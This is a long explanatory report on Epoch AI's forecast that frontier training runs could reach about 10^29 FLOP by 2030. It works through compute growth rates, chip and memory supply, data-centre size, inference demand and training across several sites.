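# AI capabilities by 2030 if compute, data, power and investment keep growing, and what they could do for scientific research

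## The question and the quantities behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved since about 2010 largely because developers have used more and more computing power to build it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a forecast from September 2025, extends that growth by five years. If the growth continues, the largest AI models of 2030 will take about 1,000 times as much computation to train as the leading models of 2025. The clusters of chips that train them will cost around $200 billion, close to 1% of annual US economic output, and will draw gigawatts of electricity, on the scale of a large city. Based on how test scores have risen so far, Epoch AI expects such models to write complicated scientific software from a plain description, help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs, and answer hard questions about laboratory protocols. It remains uncertain whether the growth can last,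 and how much science would gain if it did.

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute, founded in 2021, that keeps public databases on AI models, chips and data centres. David Owen wrote the forecast. Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose future it concerns, commissioned it, though a notice at the front states that the views are the authors' own. The commission matters somewhat. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, recommends that forecasters be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Anyone can check the growth rates, because Epoch AI publishes most of its data. Any influence from the sponsor would more likely show in the judgement calls, such as how hard it will be to find the electricity.

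Owen looks at how fast each input to AI has grown and why, and assumes that it will keep growing at that rate unless there is an obvious reason for it to stop. Owen starts with computing power, then estimates the money, chips, electricity and data that so much computing would need, and the test scores that the resulting models would probably reach.

Epoch AI starts its forecast from computing, rather than ideas or data, because it considers computing scarcer. It argues that the most fruitful new methods in AI have been general ones that let developers use more computing, and that models can now generate some of their own training data, so more computing also yields more data. Epoch AI acknowledges that its claim about methods is a key uncertainty. If new methods can improve models without the extra hardware, models will improve faster than it forecasts.

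### Training, inference and the units

This kind of AI model is a very large set of numbers and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. To train the model, the developer runs enormous quantities of text, images and other data through it and gradually adjusts the numbers to reduce its errors. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and gets a reward when the result passes a check.

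Inference means running the finished model. A developer pays for training once but pays for inference every time a user asks a question. "Reasoning" models, available since late 2024, cost more to run because they work through many intermediate steps before they answer. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this extra computing at inference has led to particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

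The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measure an amount of computation, and FLOP per second measure its speed. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce it. Epoch AI projects that the largest model of 2030 will take 10^29 FLOP, a one followed by 29 zeros. The largest AI cluster of 2020 could do about 10^18 FLOP per second, so it would have needed more than 3,000 years to train that model.

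The largest training run publicly known to Epoch AI was for Grok 4, a 2025 model, and took about 5×10^26 FLOP. The projected figure is 200 times that, so the "1,000 times" in the forecast must be measured from a baseline closer to 10^26 FLOP, which is typical of a leading 2025 model rather than the largest.

Analysts compare AI chips against Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one sum a second nonstop, they would need about a day and a half to match one second of an H100's work. Newer chips are faster, so analysts measure a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total peak speed. Chips in real use run well below their peak speed, often at about a third of it.

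An H100 draws up to 1,700 watts, about as much as a hair dryer, according to a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that includes the chip's share of cooling and supporting equipment. A gigawatt is a billion watts, enough to supply roughly a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard.

AI capability has no natural unit, so researchers rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA, for instance, consists of multiple-choice science questions at doctoral level. Once the top models all score near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer be used to distinguish them. Even before then, it covers only what its makers knew how to score. Another measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured in the hours a skilled person would need.

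### From money to research

Investment pays for chips and the power to run them, which make a training run possible if there is enough data. Training runs and better methods produce AI capabilities, which speed up research where no other step holds it back. For example, an AI system that designs a promising molecule in an afternoon does not shorten the drug's clinical trials.

The evidence gets thinner from inputs to capabilities to scientific results. Analysts can count chips and read company accounts. They can also score a model on a benchmark, though what the score means for real work is debatable. It is harder still to measure how many more discoveries a laboratory makes because of AI.

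Better methods let a developer reach the same performance with less computing. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calculates that better hardware, larger spending and more efficient algorithms together increase "effective" compute about tenfold each year, while the raw compute in the largest training runs grows about fourfold. A forecast in raw FLOP therefore understates the growth in effective compute.

Investment also depends on the progress it funds. Investors pay for the next cluster because they expect the next models to earn money, and Epoch AI cites the fast growth of AI companies' revenue as one reason to think the spending will continue. As long as each generation of models impresses investors, it helps attract money for the next. A single disappointing generation could stop the investment even if chips, power and data were available.

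### Earlier forecasts from compute

People have forecast AI from computing power since at least 2018, when OpenAI published *AI and compute*. Its researchers estimated the training compute of well-known systems by counting the additions and multiplications where a paper gave enough detail. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the fraction of peak speed actually used, which they usually guessed was a third. The two methods differed by less than 10% for AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012 that trained for under a week on two graphics chips. The compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program of 2017, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

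OpenAI's researchers wrote that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, and warned only against being confident that it would soon stop. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the pace "astoundingly fast" and asked what would happen if it continued.

Training compute did not keep growing tenfold a year. By OpenAI's figures, AlphaGo Zero used somewhat more than 10^23 FLOP. At tenfold annual growth from there, the largest training run of mid-2025 would have used about 10^31 FLOP, but Grok 4 used less than a ten-thousandth of that. Over the longer run, growth has been closer to four or five times a year.

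The slower rate has been steadier. Epoch AI notes that extending the trend in 2020 would have roughly predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024. Extrapolation worked with ten years of data after failing with six, which is some reason to trust it for another five years, though far from a guarantee.

Using compute to predict when AI will reach a particular level of ability is harder. Ajeya Cotra tried this in the early 2020s in a report called Biological Anchors, which used the human brain to estimate how much computing a machine would need to match a person, and then estimated when somebody could afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that Cotra foresaw the AI boom and was right against most of the critics, but that the headline date, in the 2050s, no longer seems plausible. Even when the projected trend is sound, the date can be wrong if the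 estimate of the compute required is wrong.

In 2025, Epoch AI declined to predict when AI would reach human level. Existing benchmarks may miss the hardest things people do, and some abilities had not yet begun to improve with scale, so there was no trend to extrapolate. Epoch AI's forecast is closer to a minimum, covering tasks on which models were already improving and should keep improving.

In its earlier study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI asked the narrower question of whether growth of about four times a year was technically feasible. It estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would permit: electric power, chip manufacturing, data and latency (the unavoidable delays while a training computation passes through the hardware). The ranges were wide, with the estimate for chip supply alone running from 10^29 to 5×10^30 FLOP. Epoch AI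 concluded that runs of about 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first constraint to limit them, followed by chips.

That would be about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The jump from GPT-2, which produced only rudimentary text in 2019, to GPT-4 was about as large. The analysts mostly left aside whether companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on that much compute. *AI in 2030* addresses that question and also covers what the models would be good for.

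### Projection and forecast

Epoch AI considers many reasons why the growth might stop and finds few of them compelling. It takes three possible causes of deviation from the trend most seriously. The first is that investors lose confidence or governments regulate tightly. The second is a shortage of chips or electricity. The third is that AI takes over a large part of AI research, which would make progress faster than the trend.

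OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole, so their share of the total has been rising. Epoch AI pointed out in 2026 that within a few years the top companies may hold so much of the total that they can grow only about as fast as production does. Capital expenditure on AI (chips, buildings and power equipment) was already approaching $1 trillion a year, so production could not easily speed up to let them grow faster.

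*AI in 2030* makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is a projection that if training compute keeps growing four- or fivefold a year, the largest model of 2030 will take about 10^29 FLOP to train, with spending on chips and power rising to match. Much of this is arithmetic. The second is a forecast that the growth will probably continue, which depends on a judgement about investors, suppliers and governments. A collapse of AI investment in 2027 would prove the forecast wrong without affecting the projection.

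A projection also lets its maker change the condition and see what happens. The model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) ties the growth of the time horizon to the growth of compute:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

If the growth rate of compute halves, the time horizon takes twice as long to double. This holds only if progress in methods slows along with growth in compute, which is a strong assumption. Of the two scenarios, one assumes that OpenAI's compute keeps growing at its 2018 to 2025 rate. The other follows the company's own spending projections, under which growth slows after about 2028 and all later milestones are delayed.

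Sarma and colleagues want more conditional questions of this sort, because a government cannot learn from a bare probability what its own decisions would change. Official bodies have mostly published scenarios instead. The five in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) range from a slowdown in AI progress to a take-off. The office gives them no probabilities and stresses that they are not predictions. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) set out four scenarios for the OECD in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. Bengio and colleagues likewise consider it plausible that progress will slow, continue or accelerate dramatically before 2030. Epoch AI, by contrast, names a most likely path, which makes its forecast much easier to check.

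In December 2026, fifteen months after the forecast, AI was still growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's November figures, the compute used to train frontier models, the most capable of their day, had increased about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. The strongest models could work for long stretches with little supervision and beat human experts in some fields. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, a testing organisation, of the length of software task that a leading model finishes about half the time. That length rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

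## How fast training compute is growing

The growth of four- or fivefold a year on which Epoch AI builds its forecast for 2030 goes back to 2010. For language models, the estimate of fivefold a year since 2020 from Epoch AI has a 90% confidence interval from fourfold to sixfold. To judge whether this can last, it helps to know where the growth came from. The compute of a training run is the product of four quantities:

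training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed achieved × training time

Epoch AI estimates that xAI (now SpaceXAI) used about 80,000 chips to train Grok 3, an early 2025 model. If these were H100s running at 40% of their peak speed for 100 days, the run took about 2.8×10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 was Grok 3 with more reinforcement learning, and this extra training used less compute than Grok 3 itself, so the estimate of 5×10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 is about what one would expect.

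Most of the growth since 2018 has come from using more chips at once. Longer runs contributed less, and faster chips contributed least. Chips already achieve a third or more of their peak speed, so raising that share cannot add much.

Training time is the factor closest to its limit. The length of runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. During a long run, chips and methods keep improving, but the developer has committed to the ones it chose at the start. A rival who starts later with better ones can overtake it.

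If a model has to be ready on a set date, a longer training run uses more compute but must start earlier, with older chips and methods. Suppose compute grows in proportion to the run's length L, and chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g. The run's effective compute is then proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much chip performance each year. With these estimates, g is ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4 per year, and this simple calculation gives a best length of about 8.6 months.

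If the trend continues, the longest runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Runs may well stop getting longer before then. Yafah Edelman, Epoch AI's head of data, suggested three to six months as a reasonable length, since a developer still has a lot of work to do on a model after the main training and wants to get a product out. According to reports that Epoch AI cited in 2025, frontier training was settling at only about two months.

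### What 10^29 FLOP would take

Suppose that a training run in 2030 lasts 100 days and achieves 40% of peak speed. One H100 would do about 3.5×10^21 FLOP in that time, so a run of 10^29 FLOP would need about 29 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold only about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026). The run would need 35 million at a third of peak speed, or about 11 million if it lasted nine months at 40%.

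The run would need more chips than the world has ever bought, but the world's stock is growing quickly. If the stock keeps growing 2.3-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI projected in 2025, it will pass 500 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. The run would then use about a twentieth of it.

Small differences in the yearly rate become very large over five years. Fourfold growth gives the factor of about 1,000 in Epoch AI's forecast, but threefold growth gives less than a quarter of that. The starting point matters as well. Grok 4's total has to grow only 200-fold to reach 10^29 FLOP, which takes the following time at each rate:

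| Growth per year | Growth over five years | When the largest run reaches 10^29 FLOP, starting from Grok 4 in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | 3,125x | late 2028 |
| 4x | 1,024x | spring 2029 |
| 3x | 243x | spring 2030 |
| 2.5x | 98x | spring 2031 |

If we count from Grok 4, growth could slow to threefold a year and the forecast would still come true. It would not if we count from the more typical 10^26 FLOP, because five years of threefold growth would then give only about 2.4×10^28 FLOP. Grok 4 is the natural starting point for a forecast about the largest run, but it may have been unusually large for its time. If so, the table's estimates are too optimistic.

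### The largest runs by late 2026

Some company may well have done a larger training run than Grok 4's since mid-2025. Josh You notes that Epoch AI has had little data since early 2025 on the training compute of closed models, whose developers keep the details private. The figure of fivefold growth "since 2020" therefore mostly describes the years up to early 2025, and is much weaker evidence about the period since then, when growth might have begun to slow.

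Outsiders are left to guess from hardware and model behaviour. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, has one such guess. It singles out Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, as probably the first models to be much larger than GPT-4 while also using up-to-date methods. It puts their pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data, at 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute, or roughly 2 to 5×10^26 FLOP. Reinforcement learning may have added about as much again. That would put the largest of these runs somewhere between Grok 4 and 10^27 FLOP, but I would not — 

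and nobody should — put much weight on a guess of this kind.

There is better evidence of a pause in 2025. Each earlier GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern. Instead, OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported. OpenAI had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance, and it was also short of chips. Josh You estimated that it had around 500,000 at the start of 2025. By the formula above, a 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP would have used nearly 290,000 H100s, more than half of the chips OpenAI had for all its work. Epoch AI's researchers expected the growth in pretraining to resume with GPT-6.

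By late 2026 the hardware for much larger training runs existed. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, could do about 5×10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 40% of peak speed. That is ten times the compute used to train Grok 4, and almost exactly what the largest run would use at the end of 2026 if training compute grew fivefold a year from mid-2025. But such a run would occupy all of the world's largest known data centre for over three months. The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has also been growing more slowly than training compute, doubling every seven months (about 3.3-fold a year) according to Epoch AI.

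### Why growth may slow

In a 2025 conversation with Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, Edelman said that growth had probably already dropped below fivefold a year. Edelman expected it to settle at 2.5- to 3-fold a year once runs stopped getting longer. This fits the estimate that longer runs supplied a third of past growth. Removing a third of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, reduces fivefold to 2.9-fold and fourfold to 2.5-fold. The measured lengthening of runs since 2020, by a factor of 1.4 a year, suggests a milder slowdown. Without it, growth of four- to fivefold a year would fall to 2.9- to 3.6-fold.

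Sevilla objected that companies were building giant clusters to train giant models. Edelman pointed out that xAI had trained Grok 3 on 80,000 chips when its cluster held between 100,000 and 200,000. Developers could sustain fivefold annual growth for a couple of years by using entire clusters for single runs, but Edelman doubted that they would. Sevilla and Edelman still expected a run of 10^29 FLOP by the end of the decade, which is consistent with threefold annual growth from Grok 4.

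Josh You bases his argument for a slowdown on the leading companies' rising share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. The world's stock of chips only tripled in 2025.

If OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share would grow by a third each year, to 27%, 36%, 47%, 63% and 84% after five years (You's estimate is about 80%). In the sixth year they would need more compute than exists.

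The room for growth would run out sooner if the world's stock of computing power grew more slowly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold chips has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at that rate, two companies that started with a combined 20% of it and quadrupled their computing power every year would have all of it in under three and a half years. Continuing to quadruple after that would require world spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year. In You's view, this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

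The shares are rough. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind led, followed by Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. If about 16 million were running worldwide, as You estimates, the five had less than 40%. But only OpenAI had published its capacity over several years, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Not all of the rest could be redirected, either. Some of it, for instance, runs recommendation systems for social media, which its owners have good reasons to keep going.

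You does not expect AI progress to hit a "wall" when the room for growth runs out. Even if spending stopped growing, companies would keep adding chips for years, and the chips would keep improving. Companies could also train new models with a fixed amount of compute. The argument implies that compute growth will slow around the end of the decade, but on the numbers above, much of the slowdown could come too late to prevent a run of 10^29 FLOP by 2030.

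### Training and inference

AI companies also use their chips to serve users. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* relies on researcher Ege Erdil's argument that this should not crowd out training, because a model trained with more compute needs less compute at inference to give an equally good answer. On the evidence so far, ten times as much training compute cuts the compute needed at inference by roughly a factor of ten.

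Suppose a lab uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 units to serve its users. If it could serve the same answers with 10 units by using 10 for training, its total would fall from 101 to 20. When a tenfold increase in training compute cuts inference compute tenfold, as it does here, total compute is lowest when the two are equal. Even if the lab needed 100,000 times as much training compute to cut inference compute tenfold, it should still use about a fifth as much compute for training as for inference. Growing use makes training more worthwhile because each saving applies to more answers.

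The argument does not apply to a developer that gives its model away, because that developer pays for the training while others pay to run the model. The trade could also become impossible, for example if the largest training runs needed more electricity in one place than anyone could supply.

The available figures on labs' budgets loosely fit the prediction. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that large developers used 60% to 80% of their compute for inference. It later estimated that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference in 2025, after using more than half for R&D in 2024. This even split only weakly supports Erdil's argument, which is about training the finished model, because R&D also includes experiments, and these took most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. Since experiments use so much compute, a lab could enlarge its biggest training run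 for a while by cutting back on them, though this would somewhat hinder its search for better methods.

### The compute shortage of 2026

In 2026, demand for AI services exceeded what the available chips could supply. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30%, according to You, even though newer and better chips kept coming out. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that companies could not get enough compute to meet full demand, even with record spending. Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times.

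Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) tried to measure the gap in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. The analysts calculated how many tokens per second the world's newest Nvidia chips, which make up about 40% of total AI computing power, could produce with Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model whose design is public. They first calculated how long the chips would need to do the arithmetic and to move data in and out of memory, then corrected the result against 111 real tests.

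The number of tokens the chips could generate depended heavily on the length of the request. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, they could generate 20 billion tokens per second, easily enough for all the world's AI traffic at the end of 2025. With 128,000 tokens of input, as in long programming sessions, they could generate only 500 million. If every software engineer who used AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, those engineers alone would use between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second.

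Epoch AI estimated that this capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that people used was growing about tenfold. The demand figure is much less reliable, because it mixes small models with large ones and some of the growth came from falling prices. Capacity has also grown faster than estimated for agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps, which strain it most. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that capacity for agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold increase is still less than half the estimated growth in demand.

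Serving users competes with training in the short run because a chip can do only one at a time. SpaceXAI, which trains its own Grok models, has rented out all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that its suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft might "prioritize their own compute needs". The shortage of compute is already expensive for Anthropic. The ratio of its revenue to its compute and infrastructure costs fell from 2.08 to 1.72 between the second and third quarters of 2026, and according to Sacra, a research firm, the company mainly blamed $5 billion of costlier short-term compute.

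Over a longer period, the competition for compute between R&D and serving models looks milder, at least at OpenAI. The company's total computing power grew more than fourfold in 2025, so compute for R&D would have more than doubled even if R&D had used all of the total in 2024 and only half in 2025. Investment in training would be at greater risk if new models stopped being much better than old ones, because companies could then earn more by serving existing models cheaply than by training larger ones. Epoch AI names this as one way such investment could fall.

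## Chips, memory and linked data centres

A training run of 10^29 FLOP would need about 29 million H100-equivalents running for 100 days. A few companies make the parts for AI chips, and they need years to expand production. A developer must also get the chips to train one model together, which becomes harder as their number grows.

### How an AI chip is made

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A lithography machine uses light to project the circuit pattern onto the wafer, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Its newest type, High-NA EUV, can project even finer patterns. However, *台积电法说会* (Zhang, 2026), a report on the October earnings call of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, says that TSMC plans to adopt High-NA EUV only in 2030. Most chips for the training runs of 2030 will therefore be made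 with the older type of EUV machine.

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced wafer fabrication. Its customers include Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, which design AI chips but do not make them. These four companies used about 12% of the advanced wafers in 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, computers and network equipment, so the four could get more by outbidding other buyers.

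That room could disappear quickly. If sales of AI computing power keep growing 2.5-fold a year, and the computing power from each wafer grows 1.3-fold a year, AI chips would need 1.9 times as many wafers every year. By 2028 they would need about 85% of the whole industry's 2025 output. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI expects advanced wafers to become a more serious constraint over the next few years, partly because Nvidia's new Rubin chips need TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

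TSMC is expanding as fast as it ever has. Zhang reports nearly 25 construction projects and planned capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. The projects include an extra 3-nanometre plant in Tainan, which should start mass production in the first half of 2028. TSMC has finished building its second Arizona plant and is installing equipment, but does not expect production until the third quarter of 2027. Even after a plant opens, turning a wafer into a finished chip takes about 16 weeks. A plant that nobody has committed to by about the end of 2027 will probably open too late to supply chips for a training run in early 2030.

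The processor also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. Chipmakers use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. HBM was the main shortage in 2026. All three companies had sold nearly everything they could make, and in May Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines.

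Demand for HBM has grown because companies are buying more chips and each chip carries more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the earlier H200. Memory rose from 52% of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

In the next step, advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC expanded. According to industry figures that Epoch AI uses, TSMC's capacity grew about 2.2-fold a year, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. The severe packaging shortage eased in about a year, but memory then became the main bottleneck.

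Finally, contract manufacturers such as Foxconn assemble the chips, ordinary processors, power supplies and network equipment into servers. More companies can do this than can make HBM or advanced wafers. The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### The stock of chips and yearly sales

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100, it grew about sixfold. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull before the release of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had no recorded sales by July 2026. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 3.3-fold annual growth covers the years since 2022, so it includes the H100 rush.

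These figures describe sales, which add to the world's stock of chips. The stock can grow faster or slower than sales. It tripled in 2025 to about 20.2 million H100-equivalents, so roughly 13.5 million were new. If chipmakers sold another 13.5 million in 2026, the stock would grow by two thirds even though sales had not grown. If sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the old stock becomes negligible and the two growth rates converge.

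If the stock of AI chips grew 2.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI projected in 2025, it would reach about 565 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. Sales have been growing faster than this requires, and the stock would still reach that level if sales growth slowed to 2.2-fold a year.

The next table shows the size of the stock at other rates and how much of it a 10^29 FLOP run would use. It ignores chips that wear out, which matters little as long as sales grow quickly.

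| Yearly growth in sales from 2025 | World stock at the end of 2029 (H100-equivalents) | Share needed for a run of 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 875 million | 3% |
| 2x | 424 million | 7% |
| 1.5x | 184 million | 16% |
| No growth | 74 million | 39% |

Epoch AI estimates that a frontier training run in 2025 used about 2.5% of the world's AI chips. If chip sales keep growing at the current rate, a run of 10^29 FLOP would need not much more than that share. With 1.5-fold growth, it would need a larger share than OpenAI had of all the chips running at the end of 2025 (about a tenth). A severe slowdown in chip production would probably rule out such a run, but a mild one would not.

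### Faster chips

As chips improve, a training run needs fewer of them. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown about 1.3-fold a year on average. Performance per watt grew about 1.28-fold a year between 2010 and 2024, according to Epoch AI's 2024 study.

Recent chips have improved more slowly than this. In Epoch AI's sales data, a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, costs about 1.7 times as much and draws twice the power. The B300 was on sale in volume three years after the first H100s. In that time, performance per dollar rose by less than 50% and performance per watt by about 26%, less than the older trend would give in a single year. This comparison understates how much better the B300 is because it leaves out the chip's extra memory, which is very useful when serving users.

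Chips can also do more arithmetic by using less precise numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers used for its usual rating, because shorter numbers need less circuitry to multiply and less time to move. A developer that trained in 8 bits, at the same share of peak speed, would need about 15 million H100-equivalents instead of 29 million. However, shorter numbers cause larger rounding errors, which can make training fail. Developers also can't halve the number of bits many times before there are too few left to cut.

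Physical limits should not stop chips from improving before 2030. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2023 how little energy conventional circuits could need, and Epoch AI cites this estimate as evidence that at least a 50-fold improvement in energy efficiency is still possible. At 1.28-fold a year, that improvement would take about 16 years. Engineering problems could slow progress much sooner.

### The largest single sites

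*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) studied 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and found that the performance of AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months, while their hardware cost had doubled every year. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and cost $7 billion.

The record for one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, but this may not be a real acceleration. The trend is based on ten observations, and when Epoch AI randomly varied the estimates to allow for errors, growth ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, which includes the rate of doubling every nine months.

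Colossus 2 will probably keep the record for a while. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that it would have 1.1 million H100-equivalents by July (the later estimate is 1.5 million), and did not expect a much larger site before the second half of 2027. The next sites due are one in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, with 3.5 million, and Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million in January 2028.

A run of 10^29 FLOP would need almost eight Hyperions, or four if it used 8-bit arithmetic. If the record for a single site kept doubling every seven months from Hyperion onwards, one site could hold all 29 million H100-equivalents by autumn 2029, or by spring 2030 if it doubled every nine months. Either date leaves little or no spare time for a run that has to finish in 2030, even if one site could get that much electricity. Developers who want such a model will probably have to link several sites.

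### Why adding chips helps less and less

In each training step, the chips process a batch of data and calculate how to adjust the model. Each group of chips usually holds its own copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The groups then have to combine their adjustments before the next step to keep their copies identical.

Adding chips reduces the arithmetic each one does per step, but the adjustments it must exchange stay about the same size. Suppose 1,000 chips need eight seconds for the arithmetic in a step and one second for the exchange. With 8,000 chips, the arithmetic takes one second and the exchange still takes one, so the step shrinks from nine seconds to two, and eight times as many chips make training only 4.5 times as fast. With 64,000 chips, training is only eight times as fast as with 1,000, and the chips spend most of their time waiting for the exchange. In practice,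 chips can do some of the exchange while they calculate, so this limit takes effect at a larger number of chips.

Developers can also split the model itself among chips. Each chip then does part of the work for every piece of data and must constantly send intermediate results to other chips, which also produces traffic.

Latency sets a harder limit. In each training step, data has to pass through the model's layers one after another, forwards to produce an answer and then backwards to work out the adjustments. Each layer takes some minimum time, however many chips there are. If a step takes at least one second, a 100-day training run can have at most 8.6 million steps. Larger models tend to have more layers, which makes each step longer, and to need more data, which requires more steps.

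Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated in 2024 that, on the hardware of the time, moving data would start to slow training noticeably at about 2×10^28 FLOP, and that latency would make runs above about 2×10^31 FLOP impossible. Epoch AI's 2024 study put the latency limit between 3×10^30 and 10^32 FLOP. If training compute grows fourfold a year from Grok 4, the largest run will reach 2×10^28 FLOP in early 2028. A run of 10^29 FLOP would be five times the size at which the slowdown begins, but still at least 30 times smaller than the latency limit. It would probably be possible but waste some of the chips' capacity. If the chips achieved 20% of their peak speed instead of 40%, for example, the run would need 58 million H100-equivalents.

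Larger batches help most directly. If 8,000 chips process a batch eight times as large, each again does eight seconds of arithmetic for one second of exchange, and the run needs fewer steps. But beyond what researchers call the critical batch size, extra data mostly leads to the same adjustments as the rest of the batch, so the model learns little more per step. The biggest uncertainty in these limits is probably how far developers can raise that size. Developers can also buy faster links, arrange the network so that messages pass through fewer switches, or design models with fewer but wider layers.

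### Training across several sites

The distance between data centres adds little delay to training. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a signal could cross the United States in about 20 milliseconds, while a training step takes several seconds. The amount of data the links can carry matters more. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that data centres could have links of 4 to 20 petabits (4 to 20×10^15 bits) per second if existing trends continued. These would support training runs of 3×10^29 to 2×10^31 FLOP, which is more than the forecast for 2030.

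With slower links, the sites can synchronise less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for, say, 100 steps before the sites combine their copies, which cuts the traffic between them about a hundredfold. But the copies diverge between synchronisations, and combining them can lose some of what each one learned, so the method may need more computing to produce an equally good model.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across several sites. Most of its computing can go into the model's attempts at tasks, which separate sites can run without constant contact. They mainly need to send back the attempts and occasionally receive updated copies of the model. Epoch AI points out that a shift towards reinforcement learning would therefore favour using several sites.

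Google trained Gemini Ultra, its leading model of 2023, across more than one data centre. But in June 2026 Epoch AI said that clusters spanning several campuses were still uncommon and had been demonstrated only at smaller scales than the largest clusters. Developers may have gone further in private, but there is little public evidence for training across many sites at the scale projected for 2030.

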